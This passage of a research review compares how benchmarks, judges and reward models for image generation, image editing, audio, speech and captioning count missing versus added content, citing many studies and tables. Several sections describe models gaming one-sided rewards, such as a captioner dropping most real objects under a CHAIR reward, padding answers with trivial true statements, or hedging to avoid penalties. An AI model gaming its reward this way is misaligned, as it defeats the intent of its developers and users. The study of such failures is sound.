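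GPT-5.4-Pro received each image before writing the criteria. This helps with absence criteria, because nobody can list in advance everything a picture shouldn't contain. If an image has a stray road sign, the model can write a criterion about road signs. But it may also adjust the difficulty of the other criteria to suit the image, a risk that Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge.

| Generator | Score | Unmet requests per image | Added faults per image | Missing elements, all images | Invented elements, all images |
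|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | not listed | 9 |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | not listed |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | not listed | 15 |

The last two columns count verdicts over 48 images. Abdoli and colleagues list only each generator's most common faults, so "not listed" doesn't mean zero. FLUX.2, for example, invented at least one element, in a picture of a mailbox. Only Ideogram 3.0 has both counts, and it left out requested elements twice as often as it invented new ones. Each image had several criteria that a missing element could fail but usually only one about invented objects, so omissions had more chances to be counted. Every generator had more added faults than unmet requests, but among the added faults, garbled text and distorted shapes were more common than invented objects.

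In the mailbox example, the prompt called for a mailbox shaped like a car, and the criteria were worth 54 points in total. FLUX.2 lost 10 points because its mailbox didn't look like a car and 5 for extraneous objects or text, so the omission lowered the score by about 19 points out of 100 and the addition by about 9. For a picture of a swimming race, the correct number of swimmers was worth 10 points, and the penalty for invented objects would have been 4. GPT-5.4-Pro chose these weights and no person checked them, so they are one model's estimate of how serious the errors are.

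### When the source image shows what should stay

In image editing, a judge has the source image as well as the instruction, and can use both to tell what should change and what should stay the same. If a user asks for glasses on a portrait, an edit without glasses contains an omission, and an edit that changes the subject's hair contains an addition. This is similar to translation, where the source text determines what belongs in the output.

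In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for image editing on about 200,000 human preference pairs. Their annotators rated each edit from 1 to 4 on visual quality and on how well it followed the instruction. The second rating combined interpreting the instruction correctly, carrying out all of it, and "exclusivity" (avoiding unprompted changes to the rest of the image). The guidelines also treated an unchanged image as a failure.

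This rating combines both errors into one score. An edit that carries out half the instruction and one that noticeably alters the background could each receive a 2. A reward model trained on such ratings has to learn from the images which fault lowered the score.

The finished model often agreed with human preferences better than general-purpose judges did, but Wu and colleagues report a persistent weakness on exclusivity. The model sometimes gave high scores to edits that made the requested local change but also substantially changed the background. In their example, an edit that severely distorted the background received a reward of about 3.5 out of 4. They don't report how often this happens. They suggest that the model has trouble balancing a successful local edit against preserving everything else. So an explicit criterion against additions, in both the annotators' guidelines and the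 model's prompt, didn't guarantee that the model would penalize them.

### Do judges notice unrequested changes?

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes a test for reward models, EditReward-Compass, with 2,251 pairs of edits, each with a human verdict on which is better. Separate groups of pairs test whether a judge can recognize which edit better carries out the instruction, which has better visual consistency, and which has better visual quality. Visual consistency means preserving unrelated parts of the image and unrelated features of the edited object. In many pairs, both edits come from the same editing model, because a reward model used in training has to compare several attempts by one model.

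| Judge | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| EditScore, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Every judge with both scores did worse on preservation than on following instructions. Scores can fall well below 0.5, presumably because a judge that rates both edits equally gets no credit. EditReward scored about 0.55 on following instructions and has no preservation score, since it doesn't rate preservation separately.

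The preservation pairs may have been harder, although people could see the difference, since a pair entered the test only if all five annotators in the final check agreed on it. Judges of clinical notes found additions much more easily than omissions, whereas the image judges had more trouble with unrequested changes. One likely reason is that an instruction names a few things to check, while an unrequested change could be anywhere in the picture. The notes could be checked one statement at a time, but the background of a photograph isn't divided into separate items to check.

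EditScore, a reward model trained for editing, scored twice as high on preservation as the general model it was built on, but barely higher on following instructions. Clearer prompts also improved preservation scores. Replacing EditScore's prompts with the benchmark's own raised Qwen3-VL-8B's preservation score on single-image edits from 0.12 to 0.26, still far below its score for following instructions (0.57).

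### Edits that do too little

An image editor could pass any preservation test by returning the picture unchanged. Some results in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* look like a milder form of this. FLUX.1 Kontext Dev, an open-weight editor, scored 3.53 for following ordinary English instructions, on a scale from about 1 to 5. With Chinese instructions, that score fell to 1.47, but its preservation score hardly changed (2.98 in English and 3.05 in Chinese).

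The contrast was sharper for tasks that required visual reasoning, such as finding the best path through a diagram. With Chinese instructions, the same editor scored 1.01 for following them, 4.43 for preservation and 4.85 for visual quality. An editor that left the diagram almost unchanged would probably get such scores, but small, neat edits unrelated to the instruction could also produce them.

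A model seems to gain little in the benchmark's overall score by preserving a picture without making the requested edit. With Chinese instructions, FLUX.1 Kontext Dev scored 1.18 overall, although its separate scores averaged 2.67.

### Training an editor to change only what was asked

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, published a training method in October 2026 that penalizes both errors. Their method, ARRO, has an editor produce a group of candidate edits for the same instruction and source image, then scores them in four steps:

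1. A vision-language model compares each candidate with the source and lists the requested changes that are missing and the unrequested changes that are present.
2. A language model merges the lists from the whole group into two shared checklists, removing duplicates and any "unrequested" change that the instruction implies.
3. The vision-language model checks every candidate against both lists.
4. Each candidate receives two rewards, r₁ = −(number of missing changes) and r₂ = −(number of unrequested changes).

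The method then standardizes each reward within the group, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and combines the two. Without this step, the reward that varied more would dominate the sum. For instance, if candidates differed by ten unrequested changes but only one missing change, the sum would mostly reflect the unrequested changes.

The shared checklists matter because a model may describe one changed background as one problem in one candidate and four in another. Removing the merging step lowered the trained editor's average score on four benchmarks from 5.88 to 4.96 out of 10. The lists also keep requested changes separate from unrequested ones. In a test where an edit correctly recolored 5 to 50 objects and changed nothing else, ARRO always counted zero unrequested changes, but EditScore's consistency rating varied.

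Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Kontext Dev with several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 5.21 |
| Penalize missing changes only | 4.09 |
| Penalize unrequested changes only | about 0 |
| Penalize both, added together before standardizing | 4.35 |
| Penalize both, standardized separately | 5.88 |

Penalizing only missing changes made the editor change too much and damage the rest of the picture. Penalizing only unrequested changes made it produce visual noise after about 170 training steps, though it might have been expected to leave the picture unchanged. Noise replaces the whole picture, so the vision-language model judging the edits should have reported an enormous unrequested change, but its count fell to zero. The model couldn't assess this kind of image, and no second reward penalized the missing edit.

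The scores in the table come from EditScore, which was only moderately accurate on EditReward-Compass. A more direct measurement used masks to mark the part of the picture that should change. On 600 examples, ARRO reduced the average pixel change outside the mask by 8.4% compared with the original editor. Training on EditScore's own ratings for instruction following and consistency reduced it by 6.8%, but lowered the average benchmark score to 3.78. So a smaller change outside the mask doesn't by itself show that an edit improved.

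ARRO's improvement was also uneven across the 18 types of edit in one benchmark. It beat the original editor on 16, with the largest gain on moving objects (from 2.51 to 4.09), but did slightly worse at removing objects and changing text. When told to include a cake, it added one but replaced the dish that was already there.

Two annotators who didn't know the purpose of each output reviewed the checklists for 60 groups of edits. They confirmed that 553 of the 565 listed problems were visible in the images, and they found no obvious omissions in the lists for 58 of the groups. This is good evidence that a vision-language model can find both kinds of error when it has to list them, at least in ordinary edits.

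Ten people then compared edits on 60 examples without knowing which method had produced them, giving 600 judgments per comparison. They preferred the editor trained with ARRO in 61.0% of judgments, preferred one trained on EditScore's ratings in 23.3%, and called the rest ties. That comparison was fairly easy to win, since the EditScore-trained editor had scored below the original editor. In a second comparison, people preferred OmniGen2 with ARRO training in 53.5% of judgments and the original OmniGen2 in 28.7%. They gave only overall preferences, so the results don't show whether they cared more about missing changes or unrequested ones.

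## What is known about missing and extra sounds in generated audio?

Many automatic scores for generated audio check whether the requested sounds are present so, like question-based image metrics, they can detect a missing sound but not an extra one. Researchers have found unrequested speech or music in 13% to 24% of the soundtracks that two models generated for silent videos, but such counts don't show how much listeners mind. In speech, the standard error formula gives a missing word and an invented word equal weight.

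### Checking for the requested sounds

A text-to-audio model generates a short clip from a description such as "waves crash while a foghorn sounds". CLAPScore, the audio counterpart of the image similarity score CLIPScore, is widely used to measure how well the clip matches the description. It gives one number for the whole clip, so it can't show which sound is missing.

Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), in *AQAScore*, instead put a question to a language model that can process audio: "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text?" The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

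P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a dog barks over the waves and the foghorn, the correct answer is still yes. The best version of this score had a rank correlation of 0.56 with listeners' ratings of a set of clips for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.43 for the best version of CLAPScore. The remaining disagreement could come from extra sounds, but also from poor sound quality or inconsistent ratings.

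Kuan and colleagues also tried a two-step method that could reveal extra sounds. A model first described the clip in detail, then compared its description with the prompt. The results matched listeners' judgments less closely, perhaps because the descriptions were poor or because listeners didn't much mind extra sounds.

*Audio-Oscar* (2026) describes a system for building complex audio scenes and includes a prompt for judging coverage. The judge receives a numbered list of required sounds and passes each one only if it is audible in the clip. The prompt includes a warning not to pass a sound merely because it appears in the caption, which guards against the leniency seen in rubric judges. A sound fails if it is missing or if a clearly different sound replaces it. A substitution therefore counts as a missing sound, with no added penalty for the replacement.

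### A reward model for missing sounds

*BATON* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to train a text-to-audio model on human feedback, concentrated on missing sounds and sounds in the wrong order. GPT-4 wrote 962 captions that each combined two or three common sounds, and a model called Tango generated five clips per caption. Annotators judged 2,763 of the clips, some for "integrity" and the others for the order of the sounds. The paper's example of poor integrity is a clip that lacks a requested sound.

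| Property | Clips | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 1,431 | 56.1% | 28.4% | 15.5% |
| Order | 1,332 | 37.8% | 59.4% | 2.8% |

Annotators could skip ambiguous clips, and they skipped much more often when judging integrity, perhaps because it can be hard to tell whether a synthetic hiss is meant to be rustling leaves. About a third of the integrity clips they did judge failed. Tango dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current generators leave sounds out.

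The reward model takes a caption and a clip and outputs a number r between 0 and 1. It learned from single clips with pass or fail labels, not from comparisons between two clips. With y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail, the loss for each clip is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

When the reward model gives a clip 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the clip passed the integrity check and 2.30 if it failed. If the check covers only missing sounds, a clip with both requested sounds plus an unrequested barking dog should pass. Training on that label would teach the reward model to score such clips highly.

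Liao and colleagues trained Tango further, giving more weight to clips with higher rewards. On the integrity task, listeners' average rating for faithfulness to the caption rose from 3.70 to 4.42, and for quality from 4.05 to 4.55. Because the faithfulness rating is an overall score, the increase could reflect fewer missing sounds, fewer extra ones, or both.

### Does T2A-Feedback penalize an extra sound?

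*T2A-Feedback* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) replaced human annotators with three automatic scores. The scores measure the presence of the requested sounds, their order, and the clip's overall quality and harmony. None directly penalizes an unrequested sound.

The method scores presence by using a language model to split the caption into separate sounds and an audio separation model to extract a track for each one. It then measures how well each track matches its description and takes the lowest match as the score, because an average could hide a missing sound. This choice made little difference, raising accuracy on one test from 89.3% to 90.9%.

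That test covered only omissions. Wang, Lei and colleagues took recordings with accurate captions and added a mention of a random sound to each caption, so that the recording lacked a sound that the caption mentioned. The score was higher for the accurate caption than for the altered one in 90.9%, 90.4% and 99.8% of cases on three datasets, compared with 77.5%, 86.4% and 69.4% for CLAPScore.

The opposite test would remove a sound from the caption, so that the recording contained something extra. The presence score would fail this test because it is the lowest match among the sounds in the caption, and removing a sound can never reduce that minimum. Suppose the matches are 40 for waves, 35 for a foghorn and 30 for a barking dog. With all three in the caption, the score is 30. Removing the dog from the caption raises the score to 35, even though the unchanged clip now contains an unrequested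 sound. An extra sound could lower the score only indirectly, for instance by leaking into the track for a requested sound.

The order score uses Kendall's tau to compare the order of the requested sounds in the clip with their order in the caption. The comparison doesn't include unrequested sounds, such as a dog's bark.

Some extra sounds might lower the quality score. Three annotators rated clips from 1 to 4, and a small model learned to predict the ratings on which they agreed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with human labels on 100 other clips. But the model receives only the audio, so while it could give a lower score to a clip spoiled by barking, it would lower the score just as much if the prompt had asked for the barking.

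Wang, Lei and colleagues used the three scores to rank 249,762 clips and trained a generator on the rankings. On 100 long captions, human annotators preferred the trained generator to the original 68% of the time for including the requested sounds and 68% of the time for quality and harmony. The paper's examples also have less background noise after training. Rewarding the presence of requested sounds therefore didn't obviously add unrequested ones, although the evaluation didn't count them.

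### Sounds with no visible source

Extra sounds are easier to count when a researcher decides in advance which sounds don't belong. In *Detecting and Mitigating Insertion Hallucination in Video-to-Audio Generation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for models that add sound to silent video. They excluded videos labeled as speech or music, then used three audio detectors to look for speech and music in the generated soundtracks. They counted a moment as an error if at least two detectors flagged it. Human annotators also marked about 85% of the time this method flagged, and the method missed about a quarter of the time they marked.

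They also tested a correction that finds the suspect moments, blanks out the model's visual information for them, and generates the soundtrack again. The table shows the share of clips with unexpected speech or music.

| Source of the sound | Kling-Audio-Eval | VGGSound | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 5.2% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| MMAudio | 12.9% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| MMAudio, corrected | 6.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
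| ThinkSound | 24.3% | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| ThinkSound, corrected | 9.2% | 6.3% | 10.2% |

The correction roughly halved the number of affected clips, but most of the usual measures of realism, relevance and timing changed by less than 3%, so a developer who looked only at those measures would hardly have noticed the difference.

Some of these sounds may not be errors. Real videos often include people talking off camera, and about half of the clips in VGGSound, a common training set, contain sound from something out of view. On AVE, MMAudio's output contained unexpected speech or music less often than the original recordings did. The corrected models' output contained it less often than the recordings on both VGGSound and AVE, so the correction may remove some sounds that a viewer would consider natural. Chen and colleagues think models should first learn to produce sound for what is visible,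 while other researchers train models to generate off-screen sound.

### What ratings and preferences record

Listeners can hear an extra sound even if an automatic score can't detect it, but their ratings often don't show what they objected to. *AudioEval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 126,000 ratings of 4,200 clips from 24 text-to-audio systems. Three experts and three non-experts rated each clip from 1 to 10 on enjoyment, usefulness, complexity, production quality and alignment with the text. The alignment rating, like the instruction-following rating for image edits, combines omissions and additions in one score.

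An extra sound, such as a barking dog, might lower the alignment rating but raise the complexity rating, which covers the richness of the sound and the variety of its elements. If a reward added up all five ratings, the gain in complexity could partly offset the loss in alignment.

The *Omni-Reward* benchmark (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes 411 preference pairs of audio clips, all generated with Tango. Annotators wrote criteria in their own words, then decided which of two clips was better on each criterion, so the reason for each preference is explicit. A criterion could easily be "contains no sounds that the prompt didn't mention".

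The paper's one worked example of generated audio involves a substitution rather than a missing or extra sound. The prompt called for a woman speaking, followed by a dog barking and whimpering. One clip jumbled a girl's voice and the barking together, while the other kept the sounds distinct but used a man's voice. Annotators were judging how well the sounds were separated, so they preferred the second clip despite its wrong voice.

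An image-editing example from the same benchmark is closer to an unrequested addition. The instruction was to replace a coffee with a beer, and the criterion required only a recognizable beer in the coffee's place. Annotators preferred an edit that, according to GPT-4o, had several glasses of beer and a changed cupcake. GPT-4o chose the edit with one glass, partly because it considered the extra changes excessive. The annotators may have applied the criterion as written, which would fit the idea that additions are penalized when someone has said what should be absent.

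AI judges did worse on generated audio than on any of the benchmark's eight other tasks. Without ties, six general-purpose models averaged 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When ties were possible, they averaged 34.8%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Jin and colleagues' reward model reached 66.4% without ties, although its training data concentrated on text, images and video. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But judges that can barely tell which clip is better are poorly suited to comparing the penalties for missing and extra sounds.

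### Deletions and insertions in speech

Errors in speech recognition are easier to define because there is a reference, the words that the person actually said. The standard measure, word error rate (WER), finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn the reference into the system's transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions, D the number of deletions (omitted words), I the number of insertions (added words), and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose someone says, "Do not take this with milk."

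| Transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do take this with milk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| Do not take this with warm milk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17% |
| Do not take this with juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| (blank) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The first transcript reverses the warning and the second barely changes it, but they get the same score. The equal weights are a counting convention and don't show that people find the two errors equally bad. WER also counts a substitution as one error, not two.

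WER gives deleted and inserted words equal weight, but only insertions can push it above 100%, because a system can't delete more words than the reference contains. A perfect transcript of the warning followed by 20 invented words would have a WER of 333%, compared with 100% for an empty transcript.

The same formula works for speech synthesis, where the script is the reference. Developers can run a speech recognizer on the generated voice and compare its transcript with the script. The recognizer's mistakes affect the result, since it may miss a word that the voice said or fill in one that the voice skipped. Because WER covers only words, a stray laugh or a burst of music doesn't add to the score unless the recognizer mistakes it for speech. Reporting D/N and I/N separately would at least show whether a system skips words more often than it adds them.

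### How to compare the two penalties

None of these audio studies plants a missing sound and an extra sound and compares how much each lowers listeners' ratings. A simple experiment could do so with two clips, one of waves alone and one of the same waves with a foghorn. Each clip is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other:

| Prompt | Waves only | Waves and foghorn |
|---|---|---|
| "Waves" | Correct | Extra sound |
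| "Waves and a foghorn" | Missing sound | Correct |

The same foghorn is then the missing sound under one prompt and the extra sound under the other, so differences in loudness or quality can't explain the result. Listeners may still prefer the clip with the foghorn, whatever the prompt. If that preference adds b points to the clip's rating, and the true penalties are m for the missing sound and e for the extra one, the measured penalties would be m + b and e − b. With m = e = 2 and b = 0.5, the missing sound would appear to lower the rating by 2.5 points and the extra one by only 1.5. To estimate b, another group of listeners should rate both clips without seeing a prompt.

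The experiment would need many pairs of clips. In *AudioEval*, experts' and non-experts' scores for individual clips correlated at only 0.37 to 0.57, so a few clips could easily give a misleading result. The extra sounds should include some that suit the scene, such as gulls over the waves, and some that don't, such as a piano. Using real recordings would avoid the unrecognizable sounds that made BATON's annotators skip so many clips.

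Researchers could test whether lists explain the penalties by giving some listeners a checklist of requested sounds, asking others to report anything that was not requested, and giving the rest neither. They could then give the same clips and prompts to reward models and compare the models' penalties with the listeners'.

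## What happens when training penalizes only one of the two errors?

A model trained only to avoid false statements can learn to say less, while one trained only to cover more can learn to add false statements. Researchers can study both effects in captioning, where a model describes a picture or video, because they can check each error against the picture or video. In the clearest experiment, a reward that penalized only invented objects cut the share of real objects the model mentioned from 71% to 21%. Other one-sided rewards did much less damage, and models that omit more don't reliably invent less.

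### Learning to mention fewer objects

CHAIR, the standard score for invented objects, has two versions. CHAIRᵢ is the share of a caption's objects that are not in the picture (1 − precision), and CHAIRₛ is the share of captions with at least one such object. Neither version counts the objects that a caption leaves out. For a picture of ten objects, a caption that names only one of them has a CHAIRᵢ of 0, while a caption that names nine of them and one that is not there has a CHAIRᵢ of 0.1. A reward of 1 − CHAIRᵢ therefore gives the first caption a higher score.

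*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with one based on F1, which gives the same two captions 0.18 and 0.9. The researchers trained InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, on photographs from COCO, a dataset that records which of 80 kinds of object each picture contains.

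| Reward | Recall | Precision | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.3% | 72.9% | 60.9% |
| CHAIR | 20.6% | 93.7% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 70.2% | 93.2% | 17.8% |

Training with the F1 reward kept nearly all the original recall, and precision was only half a point lower than with the CHAIR reward. So the model could have avoided inventing objects without leaving out most of the real ones. It left them out because the CHAIR reward gave no credit for mentioning them, and each extra object was another chance to be wrong. Short captions were already safer before this training. The model's CHAIRᵢ was 2.4% when the prompt called for a short caption and 27.0% when it called for a detailed one.

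Nguyen and colleagues trained each version only once, and their F1 score covers only objects. One caption generated after training described some zebras as "standing on top of each other", a claim the score doesn't cover.

A penalty on the rate of false statements can also encourage additions. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, warns that a model can lower the rate by adding true but unimportant statements. If 5 of an answer's 20 statements are false, the rate is 25%. Adding 30 trivial true statements reduces it to 10%, although all 5 false ones remain.

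### Overall scores can favor omissions

Training on an overall quality score can increase omissions, even though such a score should cover both errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a captioner trained on scores from 0 to 10 given by Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the judge received only the picture and the new caption. In the other, it also received a reference caption that Gemini had written. Both rewards quickly reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially without the reference. On a public captioning test, average F1 fell from 69.5 to 67.9 with the reference and to 65.8 without it.

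A likely reason is that the judge detected false claims more easily than missing facts, as LLM judges of clinical notes do. A separate check in *ClaimDiff-RL* fits this explanation. When Gemini diagnosed errors without a reference caption, it found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80, and 0.97 false claims instead of 1.52. Gemini and GPT-5.2 also agreed less about missing facts than about false claims (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.54). A score meant to cover both errors can therefore mostly penalize false claims.

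*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the overall score with a comparison of individual claims:

1. The judge lists the differences between the new caption and the reference.
2. It checks each difference against the picture, since the reference may also be wrong.
3. It records errors separately for each caption, with a type (such as a wrong count or an omitted detail) and a severity.
4. A formula converts the errors into a reward.

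The judge also treats hedging as an error when the picture is clear, because a model could otherwise avoid false claims by writing "possibly" before everything.

The method has two reward formulas. If the judge finds n differences, with a errors in the new caption and b in the reference, and all errors have equal weight, then

relative reward = 1/2 − (a − b) / 2n

actor-only reward = 1 − a / n

The "actor" is the model in training. Suppose n is 10, a is 3 and b is 5, so the relative reward is 0.6 and the actor-only reward is 0.7. The actor could add a detail that the reference lacks. If the detail is true and the judge counts its absence from the reference as an omission, the rewards rise to 0.64 and 0.73. If the detail is false, they fall to 0.55 and 0.64. Adding it therefore raises the expected relative reward if it is more than 60% likely to be true, but raises the expected actor-only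 reward only if it is more than 70% likely to be true.

In training, the relative reward produced longer captions that omitted few facts, and it raised average F1 on the public test from 69.5 to 71.5. The actor-only reward steadily reduced false claims without greatly increasing omissions, and its average F1 was 69.3.

Changing the severity weights also shifted the balance under the relative reward:

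| Weights, from least to most severe | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first and last settings, the captioner made about two fewer false claims for each additional fact it left out.

### Changing the balance without retraining

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* traces this kind of trade-off without any further training of the captioner. The captioner writes 30 candidates for its next sentence, and the method keeps the one with the highest value of

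w × (score for avoiding false objects) + (1 − w) × (score for recall)

It then repeats the process for the following sentence. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO pictures.

| Weight w | CHAIRᵢ | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 4.8% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

Lowering w adds few false objects at first and many later. Going from 1 to 0.5 raises recall by 2.6 points and false objects by 0.8 points, while going from 0.25 to 0 raises recall by 3.7 points and false objects by 16.5 points. At 0.25, the captions are better than ordinary ones on both measures, so both errors in ordinary captions could be reduced at once. Considering more candidates improves the trade-off between recall and false objects across the whole range of w.

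Even when w is 1 and recall is not rewarded, recall falls by only about five points. The method can choose only among sentences the captioner would write anyway, so the captioner never learns to write nearly empty captions. On a second benchmark, AMBER, the same setting reduced the rate of false objects from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised coverage from 49.3% to 52.4%.

### One-sided rewards that did less damage

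In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a captioner on separate scores for correctness and completeness. Their judge looks for facts in a reference caption that the new caption omits or contradicts, then checks each fact against the picture. They retrained the captioner without each score in turn to see what it contributed. The first two measures below come from one benchmark and the last two from another.

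| Reward | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Both scores | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| No completeness score | 81.0 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| No correctness score | 76.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 58.6 |

Without the completeness score, recall stayed close to its starting level. Without the correctness score, factuality didn't improve, but precision still did. So removing a score mostly lost some of the improvement it would have brought. All versions kept a small score for text quality.

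The correctness score misses some additions. The judge checks for statements that contradict the reference, so it can miss an invented object if nothing in the reference conflicts with it.

*BalCapRL* (2026) also found little harm from removing a recall reward. Without it, the captioner still beat its starting point on every benchmark and did only slightly worse than with the full reward. Removing the precision reward clearly lowered a score that depends on factual accuracy. Here too, another part of the reward remained, and this part, which scored linguistic quality, may have discouraged very short captions. The CHAIR reward, by contrast, had no other term that rewarded fuller descriptions.

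Adding a recall reward to a precision reward can improve both precision and recall. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on precision alone gave 43.1% precision and 34.6% recall, while training on both gave 48.2% precision and 36.3% recall. Training on recall alone gave 36.4% precision and 39.9% recall.

*KuaFu* (2026) reports a similar result for a text system that answers questions about long records of users' behavior. The reward covered fabrication, omission and completeness, among other things. The share of answers with fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%. Overall completeness stayed at about 91.5%, though missed or incomplete answers increased slightly.

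### Do models that omit more invent less?

*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) notes that VideoLLaMA 3 tends to write short video captions, which leave out a lot but contain few false claims.

Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, found no such pattern among six newer models. The models captioned 196 short clips. Annotators corrected the captions and labeled the errors, reviewing a one-paragraph overview of each clip and, separately, descriptions of shorter time windows. The table shows the share of captions with each error in the review of the shorter windows.

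| Model | Factual error | Important omission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 32.1% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 36.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.4% | 19.3% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.02. In the overview review it was +0.71, the opposite of a trade-off. But with only six models, a rough 95% interval around −0.02 runs from −0.8 to +0.8, so the relationship could be strong in either direction. "Factual error" also includes substitutions, such as a wrong color, so these figures don't isolate additions.

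Lu and colleagues counted the two errors separately for five captioners on 500 images. A model compared the captions with one another and flagged possible errors, which people then confirmed or rejected.

| Captioner | Confirmed missing facts | Confirmed false facts | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Lu and colleagues | 4,137 | 494 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 446 |
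| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 351 |

The two captioners with the fewest confirmed omissions also had the fewest confirmed false facts. The omission counts favor long captions, because a detail in a 1,511-word caption can count as missing from each of the others. The table also has no penalty for true details that a reader didn't want, and a caption three times as long as any other probably has many.

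### How selection can create a false trade-off

In the data from Khedia and colleagues, omissions and factual errors appear to trade off strongly if we look only at rejected windows, where the correlation between having one error and having the other is −0.52. Across all 4,672 windows, the correlation is −0.01.

The difference arises because annotators rejected a window only if it had at least one error. Suppose 100 windows each have a 20% chance of an omission and, independently, a 20% chance of a factual error, and no other errors are possible:

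| | Factual error | No factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 4 | 16 |
| No omission | 16 | 64 |

A fifth of the windows have a factual error whether or not they have an omission. If we discard the 64 windows with neither error, every remaining window without an omission must have a factual error, compared with a fifth of those with an omission. The two errors now seem to exclude each other, but only because of which windows we kept. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can arise in any study that collects only failed outputs, such as a set of user complaints.

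Even the full set of windows lacks labels for minor errors in the windows annotators accepted. Khedia and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found no trade-off, not that the two errors tend to occur together. Within four of the six models, though, factual errors were more common in captions that also had omissions. For Qwen3.8-27B, the factual error rate was 67.6% in captions with an omission and 41.3% in those without. Difficult clips could cause both errors.

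### One model's trade-off and differences between models

Changing the reward for one captioner can reduce one error while increasing the other, even if better captioners make fewer of both. Similarly, a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes, but fast typists may still make fewer mistakes than slow ones.

A simple model shows how the trade-off can disappear in a comparison. Suppose that ability (A) reduces both errors, while caution (C) increases omissions and reduces false claims by the same amount:

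omissions = −A + C

false claims = −A − C

If A and C vary independently across models, the correlation between the two errors is

(Var(A) − Var(C)) / (Var(A) + Var(C))

When models differ as much in ability as in caution, the correlation between the two errors across models is zero, even though making any one model more cautious would still reduce its false claims and increase its omissions. The correlation of −0.02 is therefore compatible with the curve from reward-guided decoding. A developer choosing a reward needs the evidence about how one model changes, and a customer choosing between captioners needs the comparison across models.

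Lu and colleagues argue that their reward imposes no structural trade-off, because it is highest when a caption contains every fact and no errors. But a captioner may not be able to produce such a caption. If it can't determine whether a dark shape is a dog, it risks inventing a dog if it mentions one and leaving one out if it doesn't. Better vision would reduce both risks.

### Rewards that count only what is present

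The opposite kind of reward gives credit for coverage and ignores false additions. CapRL, an earlier captioning method, rewards a caption when another model can use it to answer questions about the picture. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a captioner trained this way with its base model. The trained captioner scored higher on completeness (51.1 against 45.8) and slightly lower on correctness (66.9 against 67.8). Late in training, correctness fell markedly while the reward kept rising, which Tang and colleagues attribute to invented details that none of the questions covered.

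They also trained a smaller captioner on each reward separately and on both together. These are its scores on pictures that contain text:

| Reward | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness lowered completeness by almost ten points and raised correctness by about one. Rewarding only completeness did not even improve completeness on these pictures, but it improved both scores on charts.

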